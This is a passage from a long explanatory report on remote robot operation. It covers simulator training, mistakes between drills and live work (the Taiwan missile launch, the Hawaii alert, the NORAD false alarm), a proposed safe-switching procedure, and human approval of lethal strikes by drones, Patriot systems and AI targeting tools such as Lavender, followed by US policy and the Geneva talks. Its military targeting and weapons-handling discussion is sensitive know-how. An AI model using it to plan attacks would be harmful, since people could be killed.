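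Waymo could test the proposal on recorded encounters before using it on the road. Agents would answer clips of buses with and without active signals, half with the old wording and half with the new, including clips with low sun and clips in which other drivers ignore the bus. Waymo should count needless waiting as well as illegal passing, because a prompt that makes every agent choose "can't tell" would otherwise look safe. If agents wrongly cleared the car to pass 5 percent of active buses with the old wording and 2 percent with the new, Waymo would need roughly 600 answers about active buses under each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty agents answering 30 clips each would give a lower chance, since one careless agent could account for many of the errors.

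## Training in simulation and switching to live operation

Remote work suits simulation because operators can practice at the same console they use for live work, with only the source of the data changed. For example, agents testing a new school-bus question on recorded clips would use the same screens as for live requests. A ground simulator doesn't reproduce the pull a pilot feels in a real turn, but an operator in a van never feels the robot turn. Skills should therefore carry over easily to live work. But an operator can also mistake practice for live work, or the reverse, and people have died as a result.

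### What carries over from the simulator

Cleveland and Goodwin (2012), in *Can UAS Training be Done Without Live Flight?*, studied the crews of four US Army drones. These operators set altitude, speed, heading and waypoints from a keyboard and have no stick or rudder. After reviewing the Army's task lists, Cleveland and Goodwin judged that a simulator could in principle teach about 94 percent of flying-related tasks for the three larger drones. The share of all tasks was lower, about 65 percent, because setting up and inspecting the equipment requires the equipment itself. The courses for those three drones used simulators for only 40 to 60 percent of flight training.

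Even so, the researchers recommended cutting live flight by only about 10 to 20 percent. The flights they listed for removal come to more than that, such as 3 of 8 for one drone and 4 of 10 for another, so the percentages may refer to the whole course. Small cuts matter because aircraft are scarce. With two drones, giving 20 students one four-hour flight each took five days. The researchers recommended no cut for the Raven, a drone that is cheap to fly.

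The study rests on task lists, trials of the simulators and interviews with 82 students, instructors and operators, of whom 45 percent wanted more live training and 17 percent more simulation. Nobody trained two groups with different amounts of simulation and compared their first live flights. Such an experiment would give the usual measure of transfer:

transfer ratio = (live hours needed without the simulator − live hours needed after it) / simulator hours

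If students normally need 20 live hours, but only 14 after 10 hours in the simulator (assumed figures), each simulator hour replaces an average of 0.6 live hours. The simulator therefore saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% as much as a live hour.

A simulator doesn't have to be a perfect copy of the real system. Army instructors used the word "simisms" for quirks of the simulator, such as engine readings that fluctuated unrealistically during landing. They pointed these out and carried on, and interviews suggested that students had no trouble with them later. Whether a quirk matters depends on the lesson. If a simulated door handle turns too easily, an operator can still learn when to open a door, but not how much force to use.

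In principle, the operator's own console is the best place to practise. Embedded training allows this through software built into the control station. In the Army units it often failed because updates to the control software arrived before the matching updates to the training software. The stations were also often in transit or in use on missions. Some units travelled to the school or used nearby simulators.

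Keeping training equipment up to date with the drones has probably become harder since then. *Integration of First Person View drones in simulation* (Hafeneder, 2024) describes a manufacturers' event with about 25 types of small drone from one country alone, and compares their life cycle to a smartphone's. Hafeneder, an engineer at a simulator company, proposes flying the real drones in field exercises and simulating both their strikes and the jamming and gunfire used against them. This would keep the training equipment current, but the paper presents a design without training results, so it doesn't show how much live training could be replaced by simulation.

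### What simulators teach badly

Operators who wanted more live flying often mentioned the stress of it. One told Cleveland and Goodwin that "you are now flying a million dollar aircraft hits home". A simulator crash costs nothing, which is useful when someone is learning a checklist but poor preparation for a decision that could kill someone. (The stress of live operations has its own section.)

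Simulator training leaves out the long waits between requests. An instructor who has a student for an hour has little reason to have them spend fifty minutes watching an empty corridor. The student therefore answers twenty requests in a row and gets no practice at answering one after a long wait, when attention has drifted.

Simulated communications also tend to be too clean. In the Army simulators, instructors played air traffic control without the background chatter of a real radio channel. Students were often confused the first time they spoke to a real controller, but they adapted quickly. Simulated video also needs realistic interference. Hafeneder proposes adding noise to the picture as a drone nears a simulated jammer, and cutting the pilot's control when the radio link is jammed. Replaying the irregular delays recorded on real missions would be better still, because operators can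 learn to compensate for a steady delay.

Rare emergencies are the best reason to have a simulator, because causing them in flight is dangerous. But the simulation has to respond correctly to what the student does. In some of the Army's simulated emergencies, the right action didn't always clear the fault, which could teach a student to stop using that action. The developers later corrected this.

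Even a correct simulation makes emergencies seem common. Suppose that one door in five hides a gunman in training, against one in 500 on live searches. Suppose also that the camera is ten times as likely to show a certain dark shape when a gunman is there (all assumed figures). In training, the shape means a gunman about 71 percent of the time:

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71

On live searches, the same calculation with 0.002 in place of 0.2 gives about a 2 percent chance that the shape is a gunman. An operator who has learned from the simulator that the shape usually means a gunman will be wrong about 49 times in 50. Instructors should state the true frequency and include long sessions in which almost nothing happens.

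### Mistaking the mode

Acting on a false belief about the state a system is in is called mode confusion. With simulation there are two ways to be wrong:

| | It is simulated | It is live |
|---|---|---|
| The operator believes it is simulated | Ordinary practice | A practice command fires a real weapon (Taiwan, 2016) |
| The operator believes it is live | A drill or test sets off a real response (Hawaii, 2018; NORAD, 1979) | Ordinary live work |

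The cases in the table involve weapon and warning systems, not robots, but they are relevant because the people in them also worked at consoles and could not see for themselves what was at the other end.

An operator who mistakes a simulation for live operation may be frightened, but no other harm follows if everything is simulated. The mistake becomes dangerous when the incoming picture is simulated but the outgoing commands are live, because the robot's motors and weapon still respond to the console. Designers therefore need to label the picture and the commands separately.

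### The missile fired in a rehearsal

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy ship docked at Kaohsiung launched a supersonic anti-ship missile hours before a planned exercise. The missile hit a fishing boat 40 nautical miles away, killing the captain and injuring the three other men aboard.

The defence ministry published its findings that August. According to Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the petty officer in charge of firing had his subordinates connect all four of the ship's missiles to the firing system. He set two to combat mode and left a junior petty officer alone to enter the target coordinates, who then continued through the launch procedure and ordered both missiles to fire. A simulation device, which blocks a real launch during exercises, stopped one of them. The other evidently had no such device, since the ship had only two for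 its four missiles.

*MND explains cause of missile incident*, Chen's Taipei Times report on the same findings, gives a slightly different account, in which the junior man connected the extra missiles himself and hit the launch button by accident. Both accounts describe a rehearsal, so the junior man presumably thought no missile would leave the ship. His supervisor believed the drill called for all four missiles, although the plan was to simulate the launch of one. A navy vice-admiral admitted that the instructions were ambiguous.

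The supervisor was certified to manage the firing system, and the ministry found that the ship's officers didn't know the weapons procedures well despite their training and experience. Training alone is therefore a weak defence. The simulation device worked after the orders, the mode setting and the supervision had all failed, but it prevented only one of the two launches. Before a drill begins, someone must check that every connected weapon has a device.

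### Drills taken for real attacks

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's investigation, describes a drill during a change of shift just after eight in the morning. A night-shift employee telephoned the warning centre and played a recorded attack notification. The message began and ended with the word "exercise" spoken three times, but it also included the phrase "This is not a drill".

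The staff then worked through a checklist. They were to simulate the siren but use the real alert software, choosing a test message that would stay within the agency. The test and the live alert were in the same drop-down menu, and one officer chose the live one. The software displayed a prompt that read, according to staff of the FCC, the American communications regulator, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

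The officer reported hearing "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and the FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that the officer believed the threat was real. If so, the officer meant to choose that option, even though the false alert looks like a slip on a badly designed menu. Oliveira criticised the software and recommended a clearer prompt asking whether to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would catch a slip of the mouse, but someone who believes that missiles are coming will answer yes.

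A second person would probably have stopped the alert, because the other officers had heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill. Oliveira recommended requiring a supervisor's password. The agency soon adopted a two-person rule for both tests and live alerts, according to Fowlkes's testimony to Congress on behalf of the FCC, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018).

The staff knew within minutes that the missile alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction. The officer who had sent the alert did not respond, so a colleague took over the mouse and cancelled it. Cancelling only stopped the alert from reaching more phones. Nobody had prepared a message telling the public that there was no missile, and managers wrongly thought they had to consult the federal emergency agency before sending one.

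The warning centre had run the drill successfully 26 times before, but even if one drill in 20 went wrong, 26 successes in a row would happen about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26). The same officer had also confused drills with real events at least twice.

KPBS (2018) reports that the FCC advised agencies to drop "This is not a drill" from their exercises. Agreed wording is just as important when people know a drill is under way. In October 1992, the American aircraft carrier Saratoga fired on the Turkish destroyer Muavenet during a NATO exercise, killing five sailors. The Los Angeles Times article *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* cites Pentagon sources who said the crew had been woken at midnight for a drill and some of them thought the attack was real. An account quoted in *Lest We Forget* (2009), a blog post, adds that an operator gave the command "arm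 and tune". The men at the consoles took this to mean they should prepare for a real launch, but the supervising officers didn't realise what it meant. If that account is right, having two people repeat the command aloud would not have helped, because they would still have understood it differently.

### The false attack at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, a simulated missile attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that engineers were testing the computers with attack software, whose output reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger (1980), the general in command, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether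 a person or a computer had caused it.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, reports that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while working radars detected none. Satellites detected no launches either. Officers noticed the contradictions within about a minute and judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

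Harold Brown, the defence secretary, found the outcome largely reassuring because people had overruled the computer. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time or relations had been worse. His objection is a good one, since the officers' judgment depended on sensors that the test software had not reached. A robot's operator may have only one camera feed. If a simulator takes over that feed, the operator has nothing to compare it with, so it helps to have a colleague at the scene or a separately connected sensor.

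Brown barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD later went further and built a separate site for testing software. A computer in another building can't feed the live display by accident, even if someone forgets the ban.

### Hiding that the work is live

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy training to be a commander learns that his teachers deliberately deceived him and that his final simulated test was a real battle. *Beyond Ender's Game* (Crane, Benasutti and colleagues, 2018) opens with this plot to introduce a display for soldiers operating small drones and ground robots. The soldiers use the same controls to rehearse a mission and to carry it out, and the display surrounds the live camera picture with computer-drawn terrain. The sky is blue in the live picture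 and black in the drawn part so that soldiers can tell them apart, but this helps only while some sky is in view.

A commander might want to hide the switch from simulation to live operation so that the operator stays calm and doesn't hesitate. If the two consoles are identical, showing the wrong label could be enough.

The most obvious objection to telling operators that a live operation is a simulation is that they have not consented to kill anyone, only to train. Deceived operators also can't refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers sometimes must, because they have no reason to object if they think the family beside the target is part of the simulation.

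If an operator is led to believe that a live attack is an exercise, most of the responsibility falls on whoever arranged the deception, because the operator did not know that anyone would be hurt and had no reason to check. An operator who suspected the truth and chose not to ask is harder to excuse. Either way, the organisation can't honestly claim that a human approved the attack, since the operator approved what was presented as a move in an exercise.

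The operator's judgment may also be worse in a simulator, where people are supposed to experiment. The Army operators valued being able to make mistakes there, and a trainee might send the robot through a doubtful door to see what happens. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments provide some related evidence. Volunteers gave another person fake electric shocks that they were told were real and painful. A later analysis of the records found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse to continue. But the volunteers reported their beliefs afterwards, and those who had obeyed had a reason to claim that they had never been fooled.

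I find the case against concealment strong even without that evidence, because a single discovered deception would spoil the simulator for everyone. Operators who knew that any exercise might be real could no longer use it to make mistakes safely. (Organisations can also insert test cases into live work, which raises different problems because no real command follows.)

### Game controllers and reward points

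Critics of remote warfare also worry that an interface resembling a video game makes killing feel unreal. In usability tests by Crane and colleagues, students used an Xbox controller for some tasks. The students (8 in one round and 11 in the other) flew only simulated drones, so the tests can't show whether a controller makes people less careful in live work. Operators can learn a familiar controller quickly, and using one doesn't give them a false idea of what is real.

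A scoring system is more worrying, because it changes what operators gain by firing. In Ukraine, drone units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange them for drones and other equipment. Supporters argue that this directs equipment to the units that use it best, and that the videos give commanders a record of each strike. Critics say it turns killing into a competition. The public evidence comes largely from officials and the units themselves. It isn't enough to separate the effect of the points from that of better drones or a changing front, or to establish whether operators have become less careful about whom they attack.

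Awarding points for correct strikes but not for holding fire can encourage operators to fire when they are unsure. If a correct strike earns 10 points (an assumed figure, not Ukraine's), an operator who is 60 percent sure of a target can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points from firing. The penalty for a wrong strike would have to be 15 points to cancel that gain, since 0.4 × 15 = 6. For operators to gain from firing only when they are more than 95 percent sure, the penalty would have to be 190 points. Even that penalty works only if someone discovers the mistake, and a unit has little reason to submit the video. Awarding points for well-judged decisions to hold fire would reduce the bias, but someone would have to review those decisions too.

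### A procedure for switching

The procedure below is a proposal for consoles that crews use for both training and live work. It draws mainly on Oliveira's recommendations and on the device that stopped the second missile in Taiwan. Suppose the crew of an armed patrol robot has been training and must now go on duty. One operator sits at the console, and a colleague stands beside the robot.

1. The colleague makes the weapon safe by unloading it and fitting a device that blocks firing. If the robot has more than one weapon, the colleague counts weapons and devices aloud, and the switch stops if the numbers differ.
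2. The colleague moves a plug from a socket marked "simulation" to one marked "live". There is only one plug. In the first socket, it connects the console to the simulator and cuts the robot off from the console's commands. In the second, it connects the robot and cuts off the simulator.
3. The whole display changes, including the border, the background and a large word giving the mode. The position of the plug controls the display, so a software setting can't contradict it.
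4. The two people confirm the mode aloud, each from a different source. The operator reads the screen: "Robot three, live, weapon safe." The colleague looks at the plug and the weapon and answers in the same agreed words. No one uses those words in a drill.
5. The colleague writes a number on a card and holds it to one side of the robot. The operator turns the camera towards the card and reads out the number. A simulator couldn't know it, so the picture must be live, and the camera's movement confirms that commands reach the right robot.
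6. Both people log the time, the mode and who now controls the robot. They don't do any of this during a change of shift, when it may be unclear who is in charge.
7. Only then does the commander give a separate order to remove the blocking device and load the weapon.

To return to training, the crew hands the robot's live duties to someone else and lets the robot finish any command in progress. They make the weapon safe before touching the plug, then go through the display change and spoken confirmation as before. The operator sends a test command to turn the on-screen camera, and this time the colleague checks that the real camera stays still. If it moves, commands are still reaching the robot. The crew logs the change and tells anyone who might receive its messages that an exercise is starting. The weapon stays blocked throughout the training.

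The plug and the test command are probably the most reliable steps, because an operator who sees a coloured border all day stops noticing it. The crew should also prepare and practise a way to call off a mistaken command, including a message to everyone the command has affected.

Switching from simulation to live operation might take five minutes, which is too long for a police team if a shooting starts during training. At least one robot and console should therefore stay live at all times. Oliveira recommended a separate practice computer for drills, and a separate simulator is safer for an armed robot. The simulator's software can fall behind the live version, as the Army's did, so operators would still need some practice on the real console with the weapon blocked.

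In field exercises like Hafeneder's, the robot really moves and only the attacks are simulated. The robot needs separate plugs for movement and weapons, because it can still run someone over when its weapon is blocked. Hafeneder's design lets the instructor see the drone's position and video at all times and cancel the simulated jamming, so the pilot can regain control before the drone hits someone.

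## Approving the use of force by military robots

After a crew has switched to live operation and loaded the weapon, someone must still approve each attack. In most drone strikes, several people share that decision, and each knows only part of what the others know.

### One strike, person by person

A Reaper, a large American drone that carries missiles, might be circling above a patrol in a valley where fighters have attacked before. If a pickup truck drives towards the patrol, the Reaper can hold its course without help, but people make every decision about the truck. This account simplifies American practice, and details differ between forces and missions.

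The sensor operator, who sits beside the pilot, keeps the camera on the truck. Analysts at another base watch the same video and type what they see into a chat window, for example "four adults, one long object". The pilot radios this to a controller travelling with the patrol, who tells the patrol's commander. The commander decides whether the people in the truck are a lawful target and whether an attack would put others at too much risk. If the commander approves, the controller clears the pilot to fire. The pilot launches a missile, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the truck for perhaps 25 seconds to guide it.

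| Person | What they have to go on | How they can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Video, radio and chat | Refuse to fire |
| Sensor operator | Video, and control of the camera | Call for an abort, or move the laser to empty ground after launch |
| Analysts | The same video, which they can replay | Report a child or a missing weapon, but not give orders |
| Patrol's commander | The danger to the patrol, radio reports and sometimes video | Withhold or withdraw approval |
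| Legal adviser at headquarters | The rules for using force, intelligence reports and often video | Advise against it, though the commander can overrule |

Five people provide five separate safety checks only if they judge independently. If each person would miss a mistaken identification 30 percent of the time, five independent judges would all miss it about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But if everyone accepts the first description, the chance that all five miss the mistake stays at 30 percent.

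### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator drone had followed them for more than three hours. The people inside were civilians. Village elders counted 23 dead, including two small boys, while a later American count was 15 or 16. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the attack for the US Army. David Cloud's Los Angeles Times article *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (2011) reconstructs the morning from the drone crew's recorded conversations.

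An American special forces team had landed before dawn and expected the Taliban to attack. The vehicles then appeared, and the Predator's crew in Nevada soon took them for the attacking force. The passengers stopped at dawn to pray, and crew members treated this as further evidence that they were Taliban. But nearly everyone in rural Uruzgan prays at dawn, so prayer was about as likely in a civilian convoy as in a Taliban one and should not have changed the crew's estimate.

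Analysts in Florida reported seeing children. Crew members disputed this and complained that the analysts were quicker to see children than rifles. Reports sent to the ground team described the children as adolescents. The team's commander, who relied on those reports, believed the vehicles were manoeuvring to attack. By the time the helicopters fired, the convoy had turned away and was about 12 kilometres from the team.

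McHale called the Predator crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. He also blamed the command posts above the team for failing to give its commander evidence and analysis suggesting that the vehicles were no threat. The commander, who could have acted on these doubts, received them in a weaker form or not at all.

The crew was under pressure because soldiers on the ground might have died if it held back. It had time to keep watching, but another hour would probably have produced more evidence for what it already believed. It would have been more useful to have the analysts speak to the commander directly and to have someone assigned to argue that the passengers were civilians.

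### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war had little time to decide whether to fire. On 23 March, in the first days of the war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery also sent an electronic identification request but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

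The crew had about a minute to decide. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

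On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the threat was real, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready. If Scharre's account is right, the officer never approved the shot, and the accident was partly a case of mode confusion.

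In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. It counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriots were defending. If the system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an assumed figure), it would produce about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its warnings would then be about friendly aircraft, and a crew trained to trust the system would not know the share was that high.

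The task force recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. But the Patriots had engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly destroyed at least eight, so people would have died with the automation turned off too.

### Thousands of targets a week

In both cases people had one possible target to consider, but software can now propose far more. Ukraine's Avengers platform searches video from drones and cameras for enemy equipment and feeds the results into Delta, the country's battlefield command system. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, which gives no source, Avengers makes up to 12,000 detections a week. The figure appears to come from Ukraine's defence ministry, which developed the software, so it is best treated as a developer's claim. It may also count the same tank more than once.

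People review the detected targets and decide which are worth the ammunition. The number of reviewers is not public. If 100 reviewers each worked 56 hours a week, they would have a total of 336,000 minutes, or 28 minutes per target. Ten reviewers would have under three minutes per target. These estimates don't account for breaks or for the start of an offensive, when detections arrive all at once.

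However, most finds don't lead to an attack, so the reviewers needn't spend the same time on each. Suppose commanders want to strike 600 of the 12,000. If ten reviewers spend one minute sorting each find, they have 21,600 minutes left, or 36 minutes for each proposed strike. An army that reports only the average time per target leaves out the time spent on each proposed strike, which matters more because mistakes at that stage can kill civilians, while sorting mistakes mostly result in missed targets.

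The Cipher Brief piece warns that exhausted analysts will approve whatever the software recommends, and says this has already happened in Gaza. The public evidence for this is not quite that firm. It comes mainly from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described software that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the software had been wrong about one person in ten in an earlier sample.

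The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less directly over review times, because the military described what analysts are supposed to do and the officers described what they did. The military's reply gave no typical review time. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would largely settle the question, though an analyst may also have studied the target elsewhere. If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, including some 3,700 that were wrong.

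### Three views of where the decision belongs

People who want a human to approve every attack usually start from the law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These judgements depend on circumstances that can change within a minute, for example when a fighter starts to surrender or an ambulance pulls up beside a target. Software that can recognise a rifle may not be able to recognise that someone is putting one down.

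Approval also limits how far an error can spread. A faulty targeting rule could send a hundred drones after the wrong kind of truck in an hour, while a human crew that found children in the first truck would stop. The Uruzgan strike doesn't defeat the case for human approval, because supporters can reply that the approval was badly done. They would want a commander to hear the analysts' doubts, which would require more human judgement.

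Others think supervised autonomy is right for defence against a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle individually. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Suppose 60 drones arrive within two minutes and two operators, working separately, each need five seconds to approve an interception. Together they can approve 48, and the other 12 drones fly on towards a power station or a block of flats. A mistaken interception usually destroys only a machine, and the operators can still switch the system off.

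Some experimental evidence supports giving operators a veto. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation in which pedestrians crossed a robot's path and software chose the response, correctly in either 60 or 90 percent of cases. Operators who could override the software did better than the software alone, and significantly better than operators who had to approve each response. The latter group often overruled the software when it was right. The task was to keep pedestrians safe and didn't involve firing weapons, so the result doesn't show that a veto gives operators enough control over an attack.

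The Patriot cases are the obvious objection, since the Tornado also looked like an incoming weapon. An interceptor is much safer in airspace closed to crewed aircraft, or if it attacks only objects too small to carry a person.

A third group would have a human make the choice earlier. A commander decides which kinds of target a weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and has hours to do so with maps and a legal adviser at hand. The Cipher Brief piece takes a version of this view, arguing that accountability can't rest on an operator's last click under fire and that designers must build it into the whole process. Jamming strengthens the case for deciding earlier, because some drones in Ukraine can steer themselves through the last part of an attack, and an operator who has lost the radio link can't call it off.

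The weakness of deciding early is that the scene changes afterwards. The risk grows with the size of the area and the length of the mission:

expected wrong attacks = civilian vehicles per hour × hours × chance of mistaking one for a target

If ten civilian trucks an hour drive through the area and the weapon mistakes one in 100 for a military vehicle, the commander should expect 0.6 mistaken attacks in a six-hour mission. Limiting the mission to half an hour reduces this to 0.05. The limits therefore protect people, but only if the commander knows how many civilians use the road.

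### Where they disagree

Much of the argument depends on two questions of fact: whether a rushed approval prevents any wrong attacks, and whether waiting for approval leads to deaths. The answers may be different when the target is a parked truck than when it is an incoming drone. All the figures below are assumed.

| Per proposed attack | Parked truck, careful review | Parked truck, 20-second review | Incoming drone, rushed approval |
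|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target is wrong | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of wrong targets the reviewer stops | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths if a wrong attack goes ahead | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Deaths prevented by review | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Deaths caused by delay | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

For the truck, the benefit of careful review clearly outweighs the delay. For the drone, requiring approval causes 200 times as many deaths as it prevents, because more drones get through and there are few wrong targets for the reviewer to stop. People who argue about "human control" in general may be thinking of different cases.

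The middle column is harder to judge. A 20-second review of the truck still prevents more deaths than it causes, but commanders may accept weaker evidence if they know that a person will check every target. If this raises the share of wrong targets from 2 to 3 percent, expected deaths from wrong attacks rise from 0.1 without review to 0.135 with it, so the rushed approval does harm even though the reviewer stops some mistakes. Research on automation bias suggests that the reviewer may stop very few.

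Such a calculation can't settle whether an attack is lawful. Better data on review times also won't resolve the moral objection of some opponents of autonomous weapons, who hold that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, however few mistakes it makes.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" by a minimum review time or a required number of approvals.

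The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed this out and added that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons either. The directive required senior officials to review a proposed autonomous weapon unless an exemption applied. The revision kept that approach, and it exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against saturation attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

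The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for robotics careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but gives no date for the directive.

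NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision to the military's targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems in future. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but it is stronger than the commitment in the directive.

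The directive's safeguards also depend on people to carry them out. The Department of Defense's summary of the directive lists consistency with the department's responsible AI strategy among the requirements. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that 29 of the 64 tasks in that strategy were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts.

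GAO also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so these ten may not be representative. Still, without monitoring, commanders may never learn how often operators reject a target.

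### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. Its working paper for the UN talks (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning those designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", which are inherently military things such as tanks and military radars. A civilian car carrying fighters may be a lawful target because of how they are using it, but it isn't military by nature. This rule would therefore have barred autonomous weapons from attacking the three vehicles in Uruzgan.

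The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict. It doesn't ask for a person to approve every attack, so its position is closest to the third view, but with much stricter limits on the targets a commander may choose. It would still allow defences against missiles and drones.

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules (Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). The group left open whether the rules would be binding.

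A review conference in Geneva took up that question on 16 November and ended on 21 November after all-night talks. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although it has more reason than most countries to want autonomous defences.

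The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now draft an instrument, but any state that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028. Until then, the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons.

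The definition may matter as much as the legal status. The expert group's working text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those steps. A system in which a person approves each target that software proposes probably falls outside the definition, even if the person takes 20 seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets should count as part of the weapon system. Regulators could then examine Avengers or Lavender as well as the drone or aircraft that attacks. They would still have to decide how much time and evidence a person needs before an approval counts as human judgement.

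## Approving the use of force by police robots

The Geneva talks concern war, whereas police work under the stricter limits of domestic law. In the United States, the argument over how to apply those limits to robots starts from July 2016, when Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot at police officers during a protest march in Dallas, Texas. He killed five officers, wounded nine other officers and two civilians, and then took cover inside El Centro College. Joseph Hannigan, who showed CBS News the scene, said that Johnson fired about 200 rounds from there and that no officer could have approached him.

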